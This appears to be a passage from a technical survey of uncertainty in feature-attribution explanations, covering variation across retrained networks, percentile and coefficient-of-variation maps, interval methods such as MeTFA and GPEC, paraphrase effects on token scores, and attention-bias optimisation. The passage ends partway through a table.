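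An ensemble of 30 networks requires 30 training runs, while dropout and the Laplace approximation need only one. But the latter two methods vary the weights around a single solution, so they can miss differences that appear only after retraining from scratch. Few people can afford to train a large language model even twice. Fine-tuning several copies with different seeds takes less compute, but the copies share their pretrained weights, so the spread among them doesn't include variation from pretraining.

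### Separating sampling error from variation between networks

If the attribution method is random, the spread of scores across networks includes sampling error. The total variance is $\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_B^2$, where $\sigma_W^2$ is the sampling variance within a network and $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between networks.

Running the method $R$ times on each of $K$ networks makes it possible to estimate both parts. The scores are first averaged over the runs for each network, and the variance of these $K$ averages has expected value $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/R$. The variance between runs on the same network, averaged over the networks, estimates $\sigma_W^2$. Subtracting $1/R$ times this estimate from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_B^2$.

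The five retrained copies gave "France" exact scores of 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.49, which have a variance of 0.0193. If each score were instead estimated from 100 random orders with a standard error of 0.04, sampling would add 0.0016 to the variance, and the standard deviation across copies would be about 0.144. Using 100 times as many orders would reduce it only to 0.139. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a similar imbalance for models of different types. The variance was 0.007 across repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model and 0.145 across models.

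If the five scores are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval for the average over all possible copies runs from 0.14 to 0.48, and a 95% prediction interval for the next copy's score runs from −0.11 to 0.73. With 50 copies and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.27 to 0.35, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.03 to 0.59.

### Percentile maps

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) summarises the maps of many sampled networks by taking percentiles at each pixel. In the 5th-percentile map, called the Intersection, a pixel has a high score only if about 95% of the networks give it at least that score. In the 95th-percentile map, called the Union, a pixel can score highly even if only a small share of the networks rely on it. A doctor might use the Intersection to find the most dependable evidence of a tumour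 and the Union to avoid overlooking a small one.

They also prove that, for gradients, integrated gradients and a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer), the average of the networks' maps equals the map of their averaged prediction. The average map therefore explains the collection's combined prediction. This result depends on the scores being linear in the network's output, so it does not hold for gradient norms. If one network has gradient 1 and another has gradient −1, the average of their gradient norms is 1, but the averaged prediction has gradient 0.

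Percentile maps do not explain any particular prediction. Suppose half the networks give two tokens the scores (0.6, 0.2) and the other half give them (0.2, 0.6). The Intersection is (0.2, 0.2) and the Union is (0.6, 0.6), although no network gives either pair. Every network's scores sum to 0.8, but those in the Union sum to 1.2. The percentiles also do not show that the networks fall into two groups. Bykov and colleagues cluster the maps to find such groups. For one picture of trousers, the maps from a small dropout network fell into seven clusters that emphasised different parts of the picture. Bykov and colleagues present the clusters as exploratory and do not claim that they match separate peaks of the posterior.

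To test the maps, the researchers pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit was relevant to the label. They used 10,000 test images and drew 100 maps for each. The table shows two measures. The ranking score is the chance that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel (0.5 is no better than guessing). The mass on the digit is the share of positive attribution that falls on the digit.

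| Map | Ranking score: ensemble / Laplace / dropout | Mass on the digit: ensemble / Laplace / dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Union covers the object better and that the Intersection's positive scores are more trustworthy. However, the Union's high ranking score may reflect how widely pixel scores vary across networks more than agreement that the digit supports the prediction. The Union's ranking score is about as far above 0.5 as the Intersection's is below it, and the average map ranks pixels no better than chance. This would be expected if digit pixels differ from the background mainly in how widely their scores vary. A pixel whose scores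 range from −1 to 1 across networks comes near the top of the Union and near the bottom of the Intersection, while a pixel that always scores 0 stays in the middle.

The Intersection's 0.78 under the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, as it would if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Perhaps the remaining images had no positive scores left.

The differences were smaller on real medical images. Bykov and colleagues trained a dropout network on tissue patches from 200 lung cancer cases and compared its maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The ranking score was 0.65 for the ordinary map, 0.66 for the average, 0.61 for the Intersection and 0.72 for the Union, with standard deviations of about 0.17 across images.

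They also used the maps to look for shortcuts. In photographs of horses, the networks relied on the photographer's watermark, and on ImageNet they relied on Chinese-language watermarks to recognise cartons and monitors. In both cases the watermark was important in at least 95% of the sampled networks, which is good evidence that its score didn't depend on one particular setting of the weights. But the ImageNet samples were all variants of one pretrained network, so their agreement doesn't show that a network trained from scratch would also use the watermark.

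### The coefficient of variation

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, combine the mean and the standard deviation in one number per feature, the coefficient of variation:

$$CV_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} .$$

The study compares four ways of sampling networks: deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off weights instead of units) and Flipout (which draws weights from a learned normal distribution). It applies integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back to the input, to small classifiers of images from CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and FER+ (facial expressions). For price predictions on California Housing, a table of districts, it compares guided backpropagation with LIME.

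The ratio works poorly for features with little influence. The five scores of "France" have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.139, so the coefficient is 0.45. Suppose the same five networks give the word "of" the scores −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.03. The mean is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so the coefficient is 9.6. "Of" would look more than 20 times as uncertain as "France", although all five networks agree that it has almost no effect. If the last score were 0.02, the mean would be 0 and the coefficient undefined. If it were 0.01, the coefficient would be about −6.5. The standard deviation, in units of the model's output, has none of these problems. (The paper's printed formula for $\sigma_i$ lacks a square root. Taken literally, it gives the variance, and doubling every score would double the coefficient.)

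Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude from example heatmaps that guided backpropagation gives the most confident explanations, with stronger scores on relevant regions and less variation than integrated gradients. But a method can also produce stable maps because its output depends little on the network. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found that several popular attribution methods give nearly the same maps when the weights of higher layers or the training labels change. If guided backpropagation mostly traces the edges in an image, it will trace the same edges for every network, and its low variation will be little evidence of what the networks rely on.

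Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro adapt the pixel deletion and insertion tests to judge the quality of the maps. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the class score, which should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a noisy image and restores the important pixels first, so a large area is good. In their version, the order comes from the mean map or the standard deviation map of the whole collection, and they average over the images of each class.

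They report that frogs generally had the best explanations on CIFAR-10 and dogs the worst. When guided backpropagation maps were averaged over an ensemble, frogs scored 0.86 on insertion and dogs 0.30. But dogs did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.41 to the frogs' 0.65. Frogs scored higher on both tests, so the scores may mostly reflect how confidently the networks recognise each class.

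The mean and standard deviation maps also gave nearly the same results. For trucks, the insertion areas were 0.80 and 0.78, and the deletion areas were 0.62 and 0.59. A likely reason is that pixels with large scores also have large standard deviations. The test shows that the variable pixels matter to the network, but it doesn't check the size of the standard deviations, because a map ten times too small would rank the pixels in the same order and get the same result.

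Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also examine which output to explain. If three sampled networks classify a face as surprised and two classify it as happy, maps for each network's predicted class explain two different outputs, and part of their spread comes from the disagreement over the class. On FER+, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro explained the true expression instead and saw little change in the example they show. Still, fixing the output in advance makes the spread easier to interpret.

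### How much do separately trained networks differ?

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much saliency maps vary across networks trained from scratch in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. For each architecture, they trained 30 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of training images. They divided the norm of the average map by the norm of the standard deviation map to get a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio below 1 means the variation between the networks' maps is larger than what the maps have in common.

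The results below are for ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SmoothGrad averages the scores over noisy copies of the image, DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and Grad-CAM scores coarse regions using an inner layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
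| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

Even if the 30 maps had nothing in common, their average would not be exactly zero, and the ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{30}=0.18$. SHAP's ratio is only about twice that. This doesn't mean SHAP describes each network badly, because, as Woerl and colleagues point out, a method that is very specific to what a network uses may show the differences between networks more clearly. For SHAP and LIME, some of the differences between maps may also come from sampling error, which the study does not separate from the variation between networks.

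Poor training does not explain the noise. All 30 ResNet18 networks reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy on Imagenette, and images that the networks classified well did not have cleaner gradients. Wider networks had less noise, while depth and nonlinear units increased it.

Giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio for gradients from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map was equally strong in both cases, this removed only about 30% of the variance. The rest would come from the random batches of training images, so fixing the starting weights does not make an attribution reproducible.

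Averaging the maps of $n$ networks raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$. To reach a ratio of 5 on Imagenette, top-layer Grad-CAM would need about 5 networks and SHAP about 170. Woerl and colleagues recommend such averaging but warn that it removes only the effect of random training. Every network in the average still has the same architecture and training settings.

Thackshanaramana also varies the type of model. The main experiment compares four kinds of tree-based model with logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where all five models predict the same class. The rank correlation between SHAP scores averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor by SHAP score was prior convictions for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age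 for logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana attributes this disagreement to the type of model and argues that randomness in training explains none of it, because XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost makes essentially no random choices under its default settings, so a new seed probably produces the same model. In a further experiment, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, and 34% of the pairs fell below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result complicates the argument. For neural networks, the training run matters as well as the type of model. Agreement on the class is also a loose condition, since two models can agree on a label while giving it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99.

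### Intervals without retraining

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid retraining by asking how far the scores would move if the training data had contained a few more cases of unknown class. A decision tree sends each case to a leaf, and the leaf's output is the share $n/N$ of its training cases that belong to the target class. Adding $m$ cases of unknown class turns this output into the interval

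$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

If a leaf has 20 target cases out of 60, adding one case changes the proportion to between 0.33 and 0.34, depending on whether the new case is a target case. For a leaf with 2 out of 6, the range is 0.29 to 0.43, so explanations that depend on leaves with few cases get wider intervals. If the tree's structure is fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. A simple algorithm can therefore find the placement of the extra cases that moves a score furthest in either direction.

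In one example, a tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. The magnitudes of the two largest scores are 0.137 for blood glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. With two extra cases, the intervals are 0.133–0.141 and 0.122–0.135. They overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain. Both intervals are well above the one for age, 0.053–0.073.

Zhu and colleagues compare the length of each interval with the range of the same score over 100 models retrained on bootstrap samples. Retraining can change a tree's splits, while the intervals account only for changes in its leaf outputs. The range also grows with the number of retrained models. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3 standard deviations with 10 models and 5 with 100. The interval lengths therefore need not match the ranges, but the comparison can still show whether longer intervals go with less stable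 scores.

A similar shortcut is possible for neural networks. If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_k w_k h_k(x)$, linearity gives

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_i(h_k), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = a_i^\top \Sigma\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ lists the values $\phi_i(h_k)$ and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the last layer's weights. One set of network runs provides all the hidden units at once, so the variance would cost little extra. This is a derivation, which Zhu and colleagues do not test, and it leaves out all uncertainty about the earlier layers.

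### Why a user of one network might not care

An explanation of a loan refusal only needs to describe the network that made the decision. If the exact score for credit history is 0.49 in that network and averages 0.31 over retrained copies, the right answer is 0.49. Reporting the average would misdescribe the decision, and adding a wide interval for variation between networks would wrongly suggest that the exact score is uncertain.

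This objection is correct for questions about one network. Woerl and colleagues accept that it is important to explain how a particular classifier decides when checking for unfairness or leaked data. They are concerned with research that uses a network to learn about something else. For example, a pathologist might train a network to predict from tissue images how a tumour will respond to treatment, then use the attribution map to see which tissue features matter. If retraining with a new random seed moves the highlighted region, the first map partly reflected the seed.

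In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) call these two purposes model auditing and scientific inquiry. They caution that even in scientific inquiry, an explanation of the process behind the data does not in general reveal causes.

Variation between networks can also matter to someone affected by a deployed system. If the bank retrains its network every month, an applicant who spends a year improving the feature with the highest score will face a different network. The interval for that feature's score in a retrained network is then more relevant to the applicant than its exact score in the current one.

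### Intervals for the process behind the data

For scientific inquiry, averaging over retrained networks may not be enough, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Marx and colleagues therefore target the explanation $\phi(f^*)$ of the best possible model $f^*$, the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. If the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs, and the loss function rewards accurate probabilities, $f^*$ is that relationship. Otherwise, $f^*$ is only the best approximation in the class.

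They propose three kinds of interval. The frequentist version needs a model class simple enough that, with 95% probability, the training loss $L_n$ of every model lies within some $\epsilon$ of its expected loss $L$. If $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training loss, then

$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*)+\epsilon \le L(\hat f)+\epsilon \le L_n(\hat f)+2\epsilon .$$

So the best model is among those whose training loss is within $2\epsilon$ of the minimum, and the interval runs from the smallest to the largest explanation in that set. For neural networks, finding these extremes is a hard optimisation problem. If the search misses them, the interval is too short and the guarantee no longer holds.

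The Bayesian version draws models from the posterior, explains each one and takes percentiles of the scores. Its guarantee requires exact samples from the posterior, which neither dropout nor the Laplace approximation provides. The conformal version needs only a prior distribution over models. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate labels for the real inputs, trains a new model on those labels and measures the distance between the two models' explanations. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these distances, with a small correction, becomes the half-width of the interval around the real model's score. Its guarantee holds on average over datasets and models drawn from the prior, not for the dataset at hand.

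Marx and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with 100 examples and three features, two of them correlated at 0.99. They aimed for 95% coverage.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 100 refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The range of explanations from the refitted models included the true one only about half the time. In a related example, only one of the nearly identical features affected the outcome, and the refitted models consistently underestimated that feature's importance. Comparing refitted models does not reveal an error they all share, even with a hundred refits.

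The Bayesian interval's better coverage depends on the prior. When Marx and colleagues drew the true models from a distribution whose mean differed from the prior's, the Bayesian interval's coverage fell to 75%. The conformal interval still had 99% coverage in that test, though its guarantee does not extend to a wrong prior.

Choosing a prior for a neural network is very difficult. For experiments on real tabular data, Marx and colleagues drew the weights from normal distributions centred on zero, which amounts to assuming that the world resembles a randomly initialised network. Under that assumption, the conformal intervals for a dataset on car fuel consumption showed that engine displacement, horsepower and weight were all important. For a dataset on proteins, the intervals were too wide to rank the features by importance.

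## Do the scores hold for slightly different inputs?

The scores describe only one input, even if they are exact and nobody retrains the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that users often assume an explanation also applies to other inputs they see as similar.

### How a score can jump

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction switches, usually where the probability of a class passes 0.5. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels. The classifier makes the same prediction for both, but the boundary near them is jagged, so the gradient ranks cholesterol first for one patient and sodium for the other.

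The gradient jumps as it did for $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and a made-up classifier shows this at a decision boundary. Let $c$ and $s$ be cholesterol and sodium on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the classifier predicts high risk when

$$g(c,s) = 10\,(s-0.5) + 40\,\max(0,\;c-0.5)$$

is positive. Below $c=0.5$ only sodium matters, and above it cholesterol has four times the effect of sodium. Patient A has $(c,s)=(0.49, 0.52)$ and patient B has $(0.51, 0.48)$. Both get $g=0.2$, just on the high-risk side. The gradient is $(0, 10)$ for A and $(40, 10)$ for B, with no estimation error in either.

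Suppose the cholesterol reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaged over the plausible values, the cholesterol score is 16.8 for A and 23.2 for B, a much smaller difference. The median score is still 0 for A and 40 for B, because 58% of A's plausible values lie below 0.5 and 58% of B's lie above it.

### Testing the scores on noisy copies

In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) propose the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), which works with any attribution method. MeTFA makes $N$ noisy copies of the input (ten by default), runs the method on each and treats each feature's $N$ scores as a sample. For images, the noise is either a uniform or normal random value added to each pixel or a change in brightness of up to 10%.

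The target quantity is the feature's median score over all noisy copies. To test whether it exceeds a threshold $h$, MeTFA counts how many of the $N$ scores reach $h$. If the median were below $h$, each score would have at most a 50% chance of doing so. The probability of a count of $k$ or more would then be at most

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,2^{-N}.$$

For ten copies this is 0.011 when $k=9$ and 0.055 when $k=8$, so at the 5% level a feature needs nine scores out of ten to count as significantly important. A mirror-image test finds the significantly unimportant features, and the rest remain undecided. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, so it can work with this few copies.

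The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the median. With ten scores, the range from the second smallest to the second largest contains the median 97.9% of the time. (The paper's formula starts from the smallest score, which makes the interval slightly wider than necessary.) For patient A's cholesterol, the interval would usually run from 0 to 40, which is wide enough to show the jump.

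The significance map needs more caution because MeTFA chooses $h$ by sorting the sampled scores into a high and a low group, whereas the test assumes a threshold fixed in advance. The error rate also applies to each pixel separately. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if every median lay exactly at the threshold, the test would mark about 540 of them as important by chance.

MeTFA also produces a smoothed map by averaging the scores inside each interval. Gan and colleagues tested it on RISE, which scores pixels by running the network on randomly masked images. On 100 photographs, the standard deviation of the scores under fresh noise fell from 0.116 to about 0.05, even when that noise was of a different kind. But RISE is random, and ten copies require ten times as many network runs. Averaging ten independent RISE maps would divide the random part of the standard deviation by 3.2.

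SmoothGrad is a fairer comparison because it also averages over noisy copies. For gradients on noisy images, MeTFA's maps varied about 5% less than SmoothGrad's with 10 copies and about 11% less with 70. Most of the gain in stability therefore comes from averaging, and the median test mainly adds the interval.

### Measuring similarity along the boundary

Hill and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the shape of the decision boundary. Their method, GPEC, starts with a set of inputs $X_n$ whose explanations are already known and asks how much these reveal about the explanation of a new input $x^*$. It models each feature's score as

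$$E_n = \mathcal{H}(X_n) + \eta_n, \qquad \mathcal{H}\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,k), \qquad \eta_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_n^2).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is an unknown function whose prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how similar we expect the scores at two inputs to be. The noise $\eta_n$ represents the attribution method's own error. Its variance can be obtained from a Bayesian surrogate or estimated by running a randomized method several times on the same input, and it is zero for a method without randomness.

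Most kernels depend on the straight-line distance between inputs. GPEC instead draws sample points $m$ from the boundary and measures the distance $d(m,m')$ between them along the boundary, as a walker on a winding coast path would. It then averages over pairs of points, giving more weight to those near the two inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \iint e^{-\lambda d(m,m')}\,q(m\mid x)\,q(m'\mid x')\,dm\,dm', \qquad q(m\mid x)\propto e^{-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2}p(m).$$

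The settings $\lambda$ and $\rho$ control how quickly similarity and weight fall with distance, and $p(m)$ is the distribution of the sampled boundary points. Bending a straight stretch of boundary lengthens the path along it and lowers the similarity. The reported uncertainty is the variance that remains at $x^*$ after taking the known explanations into account:

$$V(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^\top\,(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\,k_* ,$$

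where $k_*$ holds the similarities between $x^*$ and the known inputs, $K$ holds the similarities among the known inputs, and $\Sigma$ holds the noise variances.

With $\lambda=1$, if one known input and one new input are both on the boundary and the path between them has length 0.1, their similarity is 0.90 and the remaining variance is 0.18. If the boundary winds so much that the path has length 0.9, the similarity is 0.41 and the variance is 0.83. A noise variance of 0.25 raises the two variances to 0.35 and 0.87.

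To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, a penalty on complexity that should give simpler boundaries. For the image datasets, they penalised the size of the network's weights. The table shows how much the average uncertainty changed between the weakest and strongest settings.

| Dataset | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | −26% | 0% | −2% |
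| German Credit | −91% | −5% | −47% |
| MNIST | −67% | −68% | −70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | −83% | −77% | −74% |

GPEC's uncertainty estimates fell far more than those of earlier methods on the tabular data, but by about as much on the two image datasets. CXPlain's estimates showed no consistent fall. GPEC took 0.11 seconds to produce uncertainties for 100 census cases, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP, but GPEC's time excludes sampling the boundary and fitting the model.

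The test shows that GPEC's uncertainty estimate follows the complexity of the boundary, which is nearly true by the definition of its kernel. It does not show that an interval of that width contains any quantity at a stated rate. The formula for $V$ also doesn't include the scores, so for an exact method such as the gradient, with fixed kernel settings, every feature gets the same uncertainty. In the example of the two patients, GPEC would give cholesterol and sodium the same variance, even though cholesterol's score jumps by 40 and sodium's does not change.

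GPEC is also limited to classifiers. In a language model, one could define a boundary between the most likely next token and the runner-up, but text is discrete, so some points on either side of that boundary don't correspond to any sequence of words.

### Where a heatmap is uncertain

*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) maps the uncertainty of heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's without adding noise to the image. It makes the ordinary map for the predicted class, and another for each alternative class with a probability above 0.00001, showing what separates the prediction from that alternative. A pixel's uncertainty is its variance across these maps. For one photograph, Grad-CAM attributed a network's prediction of "bull mastiff" to the dog's face, and VOICE marked the snout as uncertain. Prabhushankar and AlRegib suggest this is because other breeds share that feature.

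The researchers then measured the overlap between the heatmap and its uncertainty map on 500 ImageNet photographs, where 1 means the highlighted areas coincide. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the overlap was 0.39 when the network was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. The same pattern held for all five convolutional networks, but for Swin, a transformer, two of the four attribution methods had less overlap on wrong predictions. For one of them, GradCAM++, the usual pattern returned when the researchers counted only the more strongly highlighted pixels.

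Grad-CAM may correctly show the region that led the network to a mistake, so a larger overlap on wrong predictions doesn't establish that the heatmap is wrong. VOICE measures how much the important region depends on the alternative class, so its variance can't be used as the width of an interval around the Grad-CAM score.

### Text has no small noise

A photograph with slightly noisier pixels is still a photograph, but there is no word that lies 1% of the way from "France" to "Spain". Adding noise to the embeddings is possible, although the resulting vectors correspond to no token. Variation in text therefore has to come from discrete changes. If $Q$ is the rule that generates the altered texts, the target is the distribution of

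$$\phi_i(x'), \qquad x'\sim Q(\cdot\mid x),$$

and a different rule gives a different target. For "The capital of France is", a paraphrase might be "France's capital city is". Substituting "Spain" changes the correct answer. Putting "Paris is lovely in spring" in front gives the model another clue to the answer, which could lower the score of "France" without any error in the method.

Comparing token scores across differently worded inputs also requires matching the tokens. "The French capital is" doesn't contain "France", so the researcher must decide whether to compare the score for "France" in the original input with the score for "French". Sentences or passages are easier to match, but the interval then applies to those larger units.

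How robust attributions are depends on the type of change to the input. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) found that attributions for the language model BERT were less robust when digits replaced letters and more robust to ordinary typing errors, while those for ELECTRA were least robust to masked words. Robustness also depends on how the changes are chosen. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) searches for word substitutions that alter the attributions as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The result is close to a worst case, whereas an uncertainty interval needs a sample of typical changes.

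In recent experiments, rewording the input changed the attributions, but the experiments measured different things. Sakib, Wang and colleagues replaced 20% of the words in film reviews with synonyms (*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, 2026). For BERT, the average similarity between the SHAP scores of different reviews with the same label fell from 0.110 to 0.095. This doesn't show how much the scores of any one review changed.

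*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) adds a single token to the end of ten prompts and measures the overlap between the old and new sets of important tokens. The overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens that appear in at least one set. It averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If each set had five tokens, three shared tokens would give 0.43 and four would give 0.67. Rerunning the method on the unchanged prompts would show how much of the difference came from the added token.

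*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (September 2026) attributes a language model's safety failures to whole turns of a conversation. The researchers paraphrased every user turn and left the model's replies unchanged. The method's F1 score for finding the responsible turns, which penalizes both missed turns and false alarms, fell from 61.9 to 46.9, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 21.5 points for the drop. This interval is for the average drop over many conversations, so it doesn't give a range for any single turn's score.

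MeTFA's formula could supply such a range, though none of these studies tested it on paraphrased prompts to a large language model. With 20 independent paraphrases, the range from the 6th to the 15th smallest score would contain the median over all such paraphrases about 96% of the time. As with retrained copies, predicting the next score takes a wider range: the next paraphrase's score has a 19 in 21 chance, about 90%, of falling between the smallest and largest of the 20. Either interval requires 20 times as much computation as one explanation. Discarding paraphrases that change the model's answer would again change the quantity being estimated.

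### Is the variation an error at all?

The gradients of the two patients differ because the classifier treats them differently. An explanation that gave both patients the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. For this reason, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. Earlier measures of stability divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. They propose dividing by the change in the network's output or in its hidden layers instead.

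Both patients have $g=0.2$, so the output-based measure would divide by zero change in the output and indicate extreme instability, although both gradients are correct. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also look at the hidden layers, since a network may compute the same output in different ways.

The objection is right that such variation isn't estimation error, and an interval over noisy copies or paraphrases should not be presented as measuring it. But exact scores can still vary in ways that don't matter to the user. The function $f(x)=x+0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from a straight line by more than 0.001, but its gradient, $1+\cos(1000x)$, varies between 0 and 2. Someone who wants to know what happens when $x$ rises by 0.1 should ignore this variation. More generally, *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) argues that whether instability counts as a failure depends on what users need and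 which inputs they consider similar.

An attribution method can be stable without being useful. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under small alterations. A method that returned the same scores for every input would get a perfect 1.

Two checks can help separate changes in the model's behaviour from the method's error. Repeating the method on each paraphrase measures its sampling error, which we can subtract from the total variance, as with retrained networks. Ablation then gives a rough check on whether the remaining variance comes from the model or the method. For example, a method might score "France" at 0.5 in one prompt and 0.1 in a paraphrase. If removing the word lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.6 in the first prompt and 0.1 in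 the second, the model probably relies on it less in the paraphrase. If the probability falls by 0.6 both times, the method is more likely to have caused the difference in scores, although ablation measures a different quantity and can miss interactions between words.

The same check would help interpret the result in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, which kept the original labels for the responsible turns after paraphrasing. If the new wording made a turn less influential, a method that correctly lowered the turn's score would lose points.

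## How are token scores obtained from learned attention biases?

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) changes how much attention the model pays to each token without changing the prompt, whereas removing or rewording part of the prompt gives the model a different text to process. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed ABO in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* after an experiment with contradictory messages.

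### Three messages with different passwords

In one experiment, a long irrelevant text contained three messages that gave the password to an invented place as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in that order. The prompt ended by asking for the password, and models consistently favoured the first message.

Zhang and colleagues then added a bias to the attention logits of the tokens in the second message. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's attention by 2.7 before rescaling, and a bias of 2 multiplies it by 7.4. Raising the bias from 1 to 2 increased the probability of "Vin" from about 14% to about 40% and lowered the probability of "Yin", and the model's answer switched from "Yin" to "Vin".

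They concluded that a token matters for an output if more attention to the token reliably makes that output more probable. ABO applies this idea to all tokens at once by searching for the attention biases that best support a chosen output.

### The objective and the search

ABO adds the same bias $\alpha_j$ to the logit of token $j$ in every attention head and every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 adjustable numbers, however large the model is. For a target token $y$, ABO looks for the biases that minimise

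$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y\mid x) + \lambda\sum_{i}\sigma(\alpha_i), \qquad \sigma(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}} .$$

The first term falls as the target token becomes more probable. The second penalizes high biases. A large positive bias adds nearly $\lambda$ to the loss, a bias of zero adds $\lambda/2$, and a very negative one adds almost nothing. The penalty is meant to keep the biases of irrelevant tokens low, so that only a few tokens have high biases.

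The search starts from random biases and improves them with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. The learning rate is typically 0.01 and decays after a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues cap the search at 50 to 200 steps, depending on the length of the prompt, and stop earlier if the target's probability settles. They set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.

These settings limit how far a bias can move. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a bias with a steady gradient moves by about 0.01 per step, whether that gradient is large or small. It can therefore move by roughly 0.5 in 50 steps and 2 in 200. If the random starting values are similarly large, they will still affect the final scores, but the paper does not give their scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary across runs.

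Early versions of ABO had a separate bias for each head and layer. Zhang and colleagues report that this made the optimisation unstable and slow to converge without improving the attributions. Sharing one bias across the whole model also takes less memory and gives one number per token directly.

### What happens to negative biases?

Zhang and colleagues use "bias magnitudes" as attribution scores and normalise them to sum to one. But biases can be negative, and they give no rule for turning negative ones into scores. Suppose the search ends with biases of 0.8 for "France", 0.1 for "capital" and −0.7 for "of". The middle column below shows the scores that five plausible rules would give these tokens, in that order. The last column shows the scores the same rules would give if 1 were subtracted from every bias.

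| Rule | Biases 0.8, 0.1, −0.7 | Biases −0.2, −0.9, −1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 4.00, 0.50, −3.50 | 0.07, 0.32, 0.61 |
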